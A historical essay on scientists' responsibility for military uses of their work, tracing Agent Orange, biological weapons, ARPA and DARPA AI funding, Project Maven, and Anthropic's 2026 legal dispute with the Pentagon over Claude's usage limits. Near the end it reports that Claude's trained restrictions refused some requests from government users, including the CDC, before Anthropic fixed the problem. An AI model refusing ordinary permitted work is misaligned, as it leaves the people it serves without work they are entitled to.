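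According to many accounts, this discovery became Agent Orange, the main herbicide of the Vietnam War. Chou, in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*, writes that Galston's dissertation led others to develop it. Two plant physiologists from Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, told Galston that his work on TIBA led them to investigate 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, the two chemicals in Agent Orange.

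The dates do not fit this story well. Both chemicals imitate auxins, the hormones that control how plants grow. A small dose can help a plant, but a large one makes it grow uncontrollably until its leaves shrivel and drop. By the late 1930s several laboratories were making synthetic auxins. Zierler (2008), in *Inventing Ecocide*, and Huddle (1969), in *A Technology Assessment of the Vietnam Defoliant Matter*, give most of the later history:

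- **April 1941:** William Templeman of Imperial Chemical Industries applied for a British patent on his work with 2,4-D. The government kept it secret until 1945.
- **June 1941:** The American chemist R. Pokorny published an account of 2,4-D that also mentioned 2,4,5-T.
- **August 1941:** Ezra Kraus, head of botany at the University of Chicago, suggested to two colleagues that such compounds might kill weeds.
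- **December 1941:** Kraus proposed spraying Japanese rice fields, and forests that hid military depots.
- **1942:** Galston saw TIBA strip the leaves from his soybeans.
- **January 1944:** The Army made herbicides a major programme at Camp Detrick, as it was then called, where scientists tested nearly 1,100 substances.

The ingredients and the plan to use them in war therefore predated Galston's discovery. Zierler counts at least five laboratories that independently discovered 2,4-D and related compounds, and treats TIBA as one more addition to the field. The Detrick scientists may well have learned something about defoliation from Galston's thesis, and the evidence for this is what two of them told Galston. But it would have been a modest contribution to research already under way.

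Agent Orange would almost certainly have existed even if Galston had kept his thesis private. He was trying to help farmers and had little reason to foresee a weapon. Kraus did foresee one, since he had proposed it to a committee advising the Secretary of War.

### Petitions and hesitant societies

The Second World War ended before the Army could use herbicides, and 2,4-D became a popular weedkiller. In 1961 American and South Vietnamese forces began trying herbicides in Vietnam to expose guerrillas hiding in the forest and to destroy their crops. The spraying, known as Operation Ranch Hand, covered about 17,000 acres in 1962 and grew enormously after 1965.

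The Federation of American Scientists condemned the programme in 1964. In January 1966, 29 scientists from Harvard and other Boston institutions sent the White House a petition calling the destruction of crops "barbarous". President Johnson told his staff to ignore it. In September, Galston and eleven other plant physiologists sent Johnson a more careful letter that gave no military advice. They explained that herbicides meant for trees could also kill crops, that some herbicides might stay in the soil for years, and that nobody could promise they were harmless to people. They added that food shortages would hurt women and children first. An assistant secretary of state replied that the scientists had no reason to worry.

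Officials argued that herbicides were not chemical weapons because they were used against plants, and that Americans had safely used the same chemicals at home for years. But planes in Vietnam sprayed them at no less than ten times the domestic strength, over tropical forests that hardly anyone had studied.

In 1966 Bert Pfeiffer, a zoologist at the University of Montana, proposed that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society, investigate the defoliation programme. Some members refused to consider interfering with an operation that the military said was protecting soldiers. The council weakened his resolution and passed the problem to the Defense Department. The campaigners were also a minority in their profession. In one survey, 81 per cent of the scientists who answered supported the programme.

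The Department of Defense paid the Midwest Research Institute, a private research firm, to review what scientists had published on herbicides. The institute took about two months and did no fieldwork, and only 16 of the report's roughly 300 pages dealt with Vietnam. The National Academy of Sciences then checked how well the report covered the literature, but not whether it answered the AAAS's questions. The biologist Barry Commoner complained that the report was the work of "people who know nothing about herbicides".

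This probably helped Pfeiffer, because it showed that the government was not going to find out for itself. In December 1968 the AAAS finally agreed to organise a field study, but Pfeiffer didn't wait for it. In March 1969 he and another zoologist, Gordon Orians, spent two weeks in Vietnam and reported severe damage, especially to the swampy mangrove forests along the coast. He also told reporters that he had come under fire on a river and would probably have been killed without the defoliation. Supporters of the spraying quoted this remark against him for years.

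### Birth defects in laboratory animals

In 1966 Bionetics Research Laboratories, a government contractor, reported to the National Cancer Institute that mice given small doses of 2,4,5-T had produced an unusually high number of deformed young. According to Zierler, officials from several agencies and representatives of the manufacturers agreed not to publicise the results.

Three years later Anita Johnson, a law student working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, obtained a report on the experiments. She gave it to William Haseltine, a graduate student at Harvard, who showed it to Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist there. In October 1969 Meselson telephoned Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser. A newspaper reporter also had the story. The White House hurried to announce restrictions on 2,4,5-T before the story appeared, but the spraying continued.

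Dow, one of the manufacturers of 2,4,5-T, objected that the laboratory doses were far higher than anyone would encounter. It later blamed dioxin, a very poisonous by-product of making the chemical. Government scientists then found that even pure 2,4,5-T deformed mice. In April 1970 the government suspended the use of 2,4,5-T around homes and on food crops, and the Defense Department suspended the use of Agent Orange.

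The evidence came from rodents, and nobody had shown that the spraying harmed human babies. But officials had spent years assuring people that the chemical was safe, and now they had to explain why they would not allow it in American gardens.

### The 1970 field study

Meselson led the AAAS study. He brought the forester Arthur Westing, the surgeon John Constable and Robert Cook, a student of Galston's. In August 1970 they travelled around South Vietnam by plane, helicopter, jeep and boat. The American ambassador, Ellsworth Bunker, supported them, but the military would not tell them which areas it had sprayed, when, or with what.

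They estimated that the spraying had "utterly destroyed" between a fifth and a half of the country's mangroves, about 1,400 square kilometres, with almost no sign of recovery. Perhaps half the trees in the mature hardwood forests north and west of Saigon were dead. They also judged the crop destruction a near-total failure, because civilians, particularly the Montagnard peoples of the highlands, would have eaten nearly all the food.

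The team could not show that the herbicides had caused birth defects. Recorded stillbirths had fallen over the previous decade, and deformities did not seem more common in heavily sprayed areas, though wartime hospital records were too poor to settle the matter. The lack of proof did little to weaken the team's case, because the damage to the mangroves was easy to see. Newspapers printed the team's aerial photographs of living and dead forest side by side.

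### What ended the spraying

On 26 December 1970 the AAAS called for a rapid end to the use of herbicides in Vietnam. The White House announced a phase-out the same day. Meselson had briefed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, eleven days earlier, so the timing was probably deliberate. The spraying ended in 1971.

By then the military had sprayed about 20 million gallons of herbicide, according to Zierler. Chou puts the total at about 19 million, of which 11.2 million were Agent Orange. The military sprayed three quarters of Zierler's total between 1966 and 1969, after Johnson had started to receive petitions. The campaign had no visible effect on the programme in those years, when spraying was heaviest.

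Zierler argues that the scientists forced the end of the spraying, but some of his evidence suggests other causes. American troops were leaving Vietnam. The military, citing its budget, had cut spraying flights before Meselson's team arrived and was clearing forest with large bulldozers instead. The laboratory results had already ended the use of Agent Orange. The scientists had helped make those results public, and they made it harder to resume spraying with another chemical. They probably shortened the programme, which was already in decline, but nobody can say by how much.

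Scientists who opposed the use of herbicides in Vietnam had more influence on later wars, partly because of a mistake by Nixon. In 1970 he asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the United States had never ratified. He insisted that it did not cover herbicides or tear gas. Meselson, Westing and Galston told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it should cover both. William Fulbright, the committee's chairman, agreed and refused to let the treaty through on Nixon's terms.

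The deadlock lasted until December 1974, when President Ford's administration promised not to use herbicides first in war, except to clear vegetation around American bases. The Senate then approved the treaty. Ford never conceded that the treaty itself prohibits herbicides, so his promise was a national policy that a later president could reverse, though doing so would be politically damaging.

Galston had by then coined the word "ecocide" for destroying the environment people live in, and wanted it treated as a crime. But he objected to herbicides partly because he objected to the Vietnam War. He told Zierler that he would have supported using them if they could have exposed German gunners on the beaches of Normandy.

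### Meselson and biological weapons

Meselson began studying biological weapons in 1963, when he worked for the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His case against them relied more on the national interest than on their cruelty. He thought "modern war should be kept as expensive as possible". Germ weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so if the United States perfected them, it would show much poorer countries how to threaten it.

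Meselson made this case to Fulbright's committee in April 1969. The same day Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, requested a review of chemical and biological weapons, partly to calm critics in Congress. Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, ran the review. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons completely and ordered the Defense Department to dismantle its offensive programme, but he kept chemical weapons for retaliation.

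This is a clear case of control in the sense used here, because the United States gave up weapons it had already developed. Meselson deserves some of the credit, but the government was fairly easy to persuade. Germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon also wanted to look like a leader in disarmament while the war was making him unpopular. As several members of Congress complained, he kept the weapons the country was using and gave up ones it had in storage.

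In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol had prohibited only their use.

### Biopreparat and the missing inspectors

The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials thought the weapons had little military value, which made them easy to give up. This was also part of the reason they accepted such weak checks, since a country that cheated would not gain much.

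About two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Its scientists secretly worked on smallpox and on strains of plague and anthrax that would resist antibiotics. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some scientists had pushed for weapons research themselves. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist at the Academy of Sciences, had helped persuade Soviet leaders that the new genetics could produce better weapons.

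Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, wrote in his memoir that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. As far as anyone can tell, he was sincere, but for years secrecy kept him from learning that he was wrong. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found that the weapons work had stopped. He moved to the United States the following year.

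The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years by then, but it had done less to expose the programme than Pasechnik did. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

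Meselson's own experience shows how hard it was for outsiders to check what the Soviet Union was doing. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson thought for years that the Soviet explanation was plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city that interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which showed that the anthrax had leaked from there.

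He had also gone to see for himself in Vietnam, where an American ambassador let him in while the spraying was still going on, but he had to wait 13 years to visit Sverdlovsk. Even a willing inspector would struggle, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it doubted that they would catch cheats. Half a century after it was signed, the convention still had no inspectorate.

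### Why these campaigns got further than most

The campaign against the military use of herbicides failed in 1966 but made progress in 1970, even though many of the same people made similar arguments. Comparing the two years, and then looking at biological weapons, gives some idea of what affected the outcomes.

| | Herbicides, 1966 | Herbicides, 1970 | Biological weapons, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
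| Measured harm | Very little | Dead forests; deformed mice | None from American use in war |
| Military value, according to officials | High | Still useful, but bulldozers could replace some spraying | Low |
| Allies in government | A few members of Congress | Fulbright's committee; Bunker for the field study | Laird and Nixon |
| Legal norm | Geneva Protocol, not ratified, meaning disputed | The same, with Nixon seeking ratification | Geneva Protocol clearly covered them |
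| Result | A dismissive letter | Phase-out, and later a promise | Programme dismantled |

Measurements of the damage herbicides caused helped the campaign against them because officials could no longer deny it. Public knowledge of fallout had earlier helped the test-ban campaign. The physicists who boycotted missile defence had no comparable evidence because the system they opposed did not yet exist. But Nixon gave up biological weapons without such evidence, so it is not essential when a weapon seems nearly useless.

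The legal norm did little by itself. The Geneva Protocol did not change between 1966 and 1970, and Johnson's officials interpreted it their way. It became useful when Nixon needed the Senate's approval and Fulbright could set conditions for it. Both successes involved powerful allies, who seem to have mattered most. Scientists also had less control over them than over any other factor, since Fulbright had turned against the war for his own reasons. This conclusion is rough because there are so few cases.

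### Galston's view of responsibility

In a 1972 article on the herbicide campaign, Galston wrote that he used to think scientists could avoid contributing to harm by not working on projects with destructive aims. He had come to believe that almost any discovery can be misused. He argued that scientists therefore remain responsible for their work after publication and should stay involved to see that it does some good.

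Percy Bridgman, the physicist who thought such duties would cripple research, would have said that nobody can live up to this. A useful paper may have thousands of readers, and its author may know nothing about what they do with it. Galston spent years following one use of his research, and he had tenure at Yale and a famous colleague at Harvard whom Kissinger listened to. A young chemist who tried to follow every result this way would have little time to produce new ones.

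Galston's history also makes it doubtful that the duty belongs to whoever made the discovery. His compound was not in Agent Orange. He was useful because he understood plant hormones and was willing to speak, which was also true of other botanists. A more modest duty to speak up when one knows enough to recognise a harm would better fit what he did, and would not require anyone to keep watch over every paper. It would also cover cases where the person most responsible cannot act, such as that of Kraus, who first proposed spraying forests in wartime and died in 1960, the year before the trials in Vietnam began.

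## Artificial intelligence, from ARPA grants to terms of use

Arthur Galston had no legal say over how anyone used his research on soybeans, because people could read his thesis without agreeing to any terms. But a company that supplies an artificial intelligence (AI) model can make each customer sign a contract that rules out certain uses, and turn away customers who refuse. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to two such limits, and the government responded by trying to shut it out of federal and defence work.

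Earlier AI researchers were in a much weaker position. They had no product to withhold, and most of them lived on the Pentagon's money.

### ARPA's computing office

American computing depended on defence money before AI existed as a field. In the 1950s the government supplied about three quarters of the money for all computing, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and its main reason was the Cold War. The Army paid for ENIAC, the country's first electronic digital computer. ENIAC's first job, in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

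In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work on problems together. At the time, most users handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the answer, which was too slow to help a commander in a crisis. Licklider preferred to choose good people and let them choose their projects. From 1963 his office gave MIT more than $2 million a year for Project MAC, which let many people share one computer and also supported Marvin Minsky's AI group. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", received ARPA money for a laboratory at Stanford.

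These grants were looser than the contracts that students later examined at Stanford, where officials had compared each proposal with a list of military objectives. Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalled that a single "blanket grant" from the Defense Department could once support everything from AI to hardware and theory. ARPA still expected to gain better computers for commanders and a generation of trained researchers to call on.

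### Tighter demands in the 1970s

The Mansfield Amendment made it harder for ARPA to pay for research without a stated military purpose. George Heilmeier, an engineer who became the agency's director in 1975, asked researchers blunt questions, such as what exactly they were trying to do, who would care if they succeeded and how much it would cost. These questions were sensible for a radio project but harder to answer for research on how people use language.

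Under the new approach, for example, in 1971 ARPA gave several laboratories five years to build a system that could recognise connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy met the target in 1976, though only for sentences that followed a very restricted grammar. ARPA then declined to fund the next stage, so even researchers who met its target could not count on more money.

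Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had asked what the speech research was for. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he reported hearing that the Navy hoped to control ships by spoken commands. He thought such systems would also make it much easier for governments to listen in on conversations. AI researchers were therefore familiar with the idea of machines that could monitor a whole population fifty years before Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans.

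### Strategic Computing

In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, announced a much larger programme called Strategic Computing. Officials planned to spend $600 million on faster chips, AI software and new kinds of computer, and to combine them in three military applications. According to *Computing, research, and war*, an article by computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, officials expected hard military problems to "pull" the technology forward and each application to tie one of the armed services to AI research.

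| Application | Service | Intended use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Driving without a crew, for example to scout | Followed roads; DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Advising a fighter pilot on threats, faults and tactics | Worked in simulators but never entered service |
| Battle management system | Navy | Helping commanders track and assign their forces | Pacific Fleet staff used parts of it |

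The land vehicle was the best known. In 1985 it followed a kilometre of road at a slow walking pace, and within two years it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour. Shadows and changing light disrupted its camera vision, and it was far too unreliable for a battlefield. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon kept developing similar vehicles, and in 1995 one of them steered itself for most of a drive across the United States.

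The battle management system delivered the most, probably because it had the easiest task. It kept track of which ships were ready for sea and suggested replacements for damaged ones. This didn't require it to interpret images, and officers could check its advice. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, the military used a related DARPA program to plan transport. Agency officials, who had an obvious interest in saying so, later claimed that it had saved enough to repay everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

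By 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing. The money helped develop computers that use many processors at once, but it did not produce thinking machines.

DARPA also had trouble deciding whether it wanted a history of the programme. Roland and Shiman (2002) explain in *Strategic Computing* that the agency commissioned one from them, then argued with their university over who would control the findings. A new office director decided to cancel the contract because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. He reversed that decision, then reinstated it, and Roland finished the book without DARPA's money. The historians saw no sign of a cover-up, but they never got full access to the agency's records, and even veterans of the programme disagreed about what it had achieved.

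### What computer scientists objected to

Strategic Computing made many computer scientists think about who was paying them. In 1986, Thompson estimated that the National Science Foundation had funded 69 per cent of basic research in academic computer science in 1976 but only about 31 per cent in 1985, when the Defense Department gave significantly more than the foundation. The department's lead was even larger with applied research included. He concluded that military agencies now directed more than half of all academic research in the field.

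In *Military direction of academic CS research*, a shorter version for the main computing society's journal, he acknowledged a weakness in the estimate. No exact figures existed for money from industry, states and universities, so he allowed $25 million for it. He also equated funding research with directing it, which would have been unfair under Licklider.

By 1985 Thompson had some evidence that the sponsor was using its influence. In Strategic Computing, he believed for the first time, the department enforced prepublication review, with papers due 30, 60 or even 90 days in advance. A professor refused to send a student's dissertation to a colleague in Czechoslovakia for fear of offending his military sponsor, although it was cleared for unlimited distribution. In 1981 DARPA had asked universities to keep foreigners away from equipment for chip research. The California Institute of Technology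 agreed, but faculty at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused. Their collective refusal seems to have worked, perhaps because DARPA needed those three universities more than the rule.

Thompson questioned his colleagues' honesty. He thought programmes like Strategic Computing would almost certainly fail to deliver what officials had promised Congress, but that computer scientists had good reason to support them anyway. Each programme would produce some science, some jobs and perhaps something useful to civilians, and criticising it would hurt their own field, at least in the short run. If he was right, Congress could learn little about a programme's prospects from the experts' enthusiasm for it.

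Terry Winograd had worked under both kinds of funding. Around 1970, as a student at MIT, he wrote SHRDLU, a famous program that answered typed English questions about a simulated world of coloured blocks and moved the blocks on request. ARPA helped pay for it. By the 1980s Winograd was a professor at Stanford and a critic of military funding. In a 1987 paper on Strategic Computing and the universities, he accepted that the money brought benefits but warned that its conditions could be difficult to notice and even more difficult to escape.

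Winograd was also an early leader of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that had started in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of Strategic Computing in 1984. They argued that any computer system may do the wrong thing in a situation its designers did not foresee, that AI would not change this, and that nobody should therefore let such systems make decisions with potentially devastating consequences. David Parnas made a similar argument about missile defence the following year. (Suchman was still studying the subject forty years later, as one of the authors of the study of Pentagon funding calls.)

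The Irvine group had a more modest aim. They wanted the profession to discuss openly whether to take military money. They did not think computer scientists had to refuse it, although they thought some were justified in doing so. In 1987 they taught an undergraduate course on the question, and one student had not realised how much the field's advances mattered to the military. They found almost no funding for research on the subject, and noticed that people who studied it had trouble finding jobs in computer science departments.

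### The defenders' case

Supporters of defence funding could point to its results. Federal money paid for the training of many of the country's computer scientists and for most of the research equipment in university computer science and electrical engineering departments, according to the National Academies. ARPA's network of research computers, the ARPANET, grew into the internet. Researchers published most of this work, so civilians and foreigners could use it too.

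One of Thompson's predictions was wrong, which gives the defenders some support. In 1986 he complained that the government was turning the ARPANET into a military network and would not pay for a civilian one. He predicted that private companies would therefore produce a "tower of Babel" of computers that could not communicate with each other. The National Science Foundation was already building a national network that used the ARPANET's methods, and within ten years the public was using the internet. But a civilian agency built that network, as Thompson had asked.

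The defenders' case is strong if the alternative was no money at all, but weaker if Congress might have given the same sum to civilian agencies. When defence funding fell in the 1970s, civilian agencies did not fully replace it in other fields, so the defenders were probably right to be pessimistic about Congress. Still, the funding gave researchers no influence over how their work was later used. An AI researcher who published a method in 1975 had no more say than any other citizen over a targeting system that used it in 2025.

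### How terms of use work

AI companies own their models and do not have to publish them, so they can set conditions on their use. Customers promise to follow these conditions, called terms of use or usage policies, in return for access. Lawyers and policy staff at the company write the terms, and executives approve them. The researchers who built the model may have strong opinions about the terms, but they usually do not get to vote on them.

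Either side can walk away before signing a contract, but afterwards the supplier has to check whether the customer is keeping its promise. The supplier usually runs an ordinary commercial customer's model on computers it can monitor, so it can look for forbidden requests and cut off the account. A military customer runs the model on classified networks, where the supplier may not see any of the requests.

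A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This works even where nobody is monitoring how the model is used, but it is less precise than a contract. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous diseases may also refuse a government scientist trying to stop an epidemic. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can retrain it, and both contract terms and trained refusals become very hard to enforce.

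### Google and Project Maven

The first big dispute of this kind began inside Google. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which would use software to pick out objects such as vehicles and people in drone video, because analysts had far more of it than they could watch. Google took a contract to help, and most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018.

More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google's managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to look at. This was true, but finding a target is a large part of attacking it. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. It also said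 it would keep working with the military in other areas.

The protest changed what Google did, which is more than most Cold War refusals achieved. Google's staff were hard to replace, and the company could easily afford to lose a small contract. But the protest did not keep AI out of Maven. Other companies, including Palantir, a maker of data analysis software, took over the work, and Maven later became a much larger system for finding and choosing targets.

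In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. No contract bound the company to the list, so Google could delete it without anyone's permission. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

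Employees could still resign, as Sofia Liguori did from Google DeepMind in October 2026, but the company kept its models, its contracts and the right to change its principles again.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, through Palantir in November 2024, according to a federal court's preliminary injunction ruling. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. These terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a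 two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon at first accepted those terms without calling them a danger. During the same period, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

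Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mostly technical reasons for the limits on Claude's use in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, telling the court that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

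The Pentagon's case was about who should decide. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense), told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would have a veto over his department. Teller made the same argument from democracy to Szilard in 1945, and it has some force, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested in December that officers could phone for permission when they needed an exception. A commander under attack would reasonably object to that.

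However, Anthropic was offering a product with two conditions, not asking to control the armed forces. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The stronger version of the Pentagon's worry is that a few companies might own all the best models and agree on the same conditions, leaving elected officials with no alternative. Hegseth evidently did not think this had happened, since he boasted of having many other suppliers.

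### What the government did in reply

Between January and March 2026 the government used or threatened almost every response a state has to a supplier's terms. From the mildest to the most severe, they were:

1. **Stop buying.** President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude.
2. **Set its own standard terms.** In January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".
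3. **Exclude the supplier.** In March he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", under laws that Congress had written mainly with sabotage and spying in mind.
4. **Cut off its other customers.** Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business that had nothing to do with the military.
5. **Compel it.** Hegseth had warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He did not go through with this.

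Lin noticed that the third and fifth are hard to combine, because a product can hardly be both a threat to national security and essential to it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "we are very close here."

The fourth response explains why the government had so much power over the company. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue by several billion dollars in 2026 alone. A professor who turned down an Army contract in 1970 lost that contract and perhaps the next one, while Anthropic risked losing business with firms that also made something for the Pentagon.

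### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin issued a temporary order in March and a final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. She blocked the measures permanently.

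Part of her reasoning rested on evidence that once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't alter it, shut it down or read what the Pentagon types into it. This contradicted Michael's written claim that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. Claude Gov records scores for risky requests, but Anthropic cannot see them. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use. By August the government had dropped the argument about secret access and relied on a lack of "trust".

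This finding helped Anthropic in court, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that terms of use will control the military. Lin described the limits as purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or detect a breach. It would have to learn of a breach from a journalist, a leak, a contractor or the Pentagon itself, which is roughly how Galston's generation found out about herbicides.

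The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed about the exclusion. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld Hegseth's order under the other law. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's political views.

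The judges in Washington have a point about training. A model that refuses an order at a bad moment could get someone killed, whatever the contract allows. The one such incident that Lin discusses was less alarming. The ordinary commercial model turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Hegseth's public statement, which accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", suggests that he was concerned with more than a contract term.

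Neither court said the Pentagon had to keep using Claude. In a March 2026 order, Lin (2026) expressly left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. The courts disagreed about how much further the government could go.

The dispute was still open at the end of November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing a month later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion from military systems remains in force. It may also affect work it does not cover, as lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider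 whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic kept its two limits, so it did not have to supply Claude for uses it opposed, but it may not have prevented those uses. Lin's account does not show that the Pentagon had tried to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing while the limits applied, and the Pentagon can now ask other companies for models without them. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's stated safeguards as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor at a difficult time, so his description is not independent evidence about the agreement.

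Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. They argued that its refusal deserved protection, though their own employers kept selling to the Pentagon. During the Cold War, by contrast, a scientist's refusal usually only gave a competitor an opening.

### Claude and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the six-month phase-out. Maven, by then a Palantir system, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

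According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports based on American officials blame old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on and too much reliance on AI for what went wrong. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Both accounts could be right. If someone had left the school on a list of military buildings, software that worked perfectly would still have offered it as a target, and faster than a human analyst could have.

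Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but it is not publicly known whether Claude had any part in choosing the school. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, when asked about this, said that a person makes the final decision about a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. His answer fits the evidence in Lin's court that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks its model to do, though some readers may find the answer evasive.

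Anthropic's terms probably would not have prevented the strike that killed children in Minab, even if the company had been able to enforce them. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision, but Amodei described a system in which people approve the targets. The terms also expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. In February Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

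Limits that depend on a human being in charge often have this problem, since an officer who has to approve hundreds of targets in a day may have very little time for each. Kistiakowsky's advisers made a similar mistake with the Vietnam barrier when they worried more about what policy it would serve than about who would be near the sensors.

### How far the Cold War comparison goes

Some things have hardly changed since the 1960s. The armed forces want to decide for themselves how to use what they buy. When one scientist or company refuses work, others are usually willing to do it, as Palantir was after Google left Maven. Secrecy still keeps inventors from learning what happened to their inventions.

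But an AI company is in a different position from a professor. Licklider's grantees needed ARPA's money to do any research at all. Anthropic came to the Pentagon with a finished product and a large civilian business, so it could afford to refuse a contract that would have funded a whole university department for years. Private ownership also takes the decision away from scientists. Norbert Wiener needed nobody's consent when he decided not to share his work on missiles. An engineer at Google or Anthropic who feels the same way has to persuade executives, who must also think about investors and competitors.

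A model is also more general than most of what Cold War scientists produced. Someone who studied rotor noise could guess that the Army wanted quieter helicopters. The same copy of Claude can write a supply order and summarise reports about possible targets, so a supplier can be certain that the military will use the model but unable to foresee any particular use. It is very hard to write a rule that allows the first task and stops the second, particularly if nobody outside the military can see which task the model is doing.

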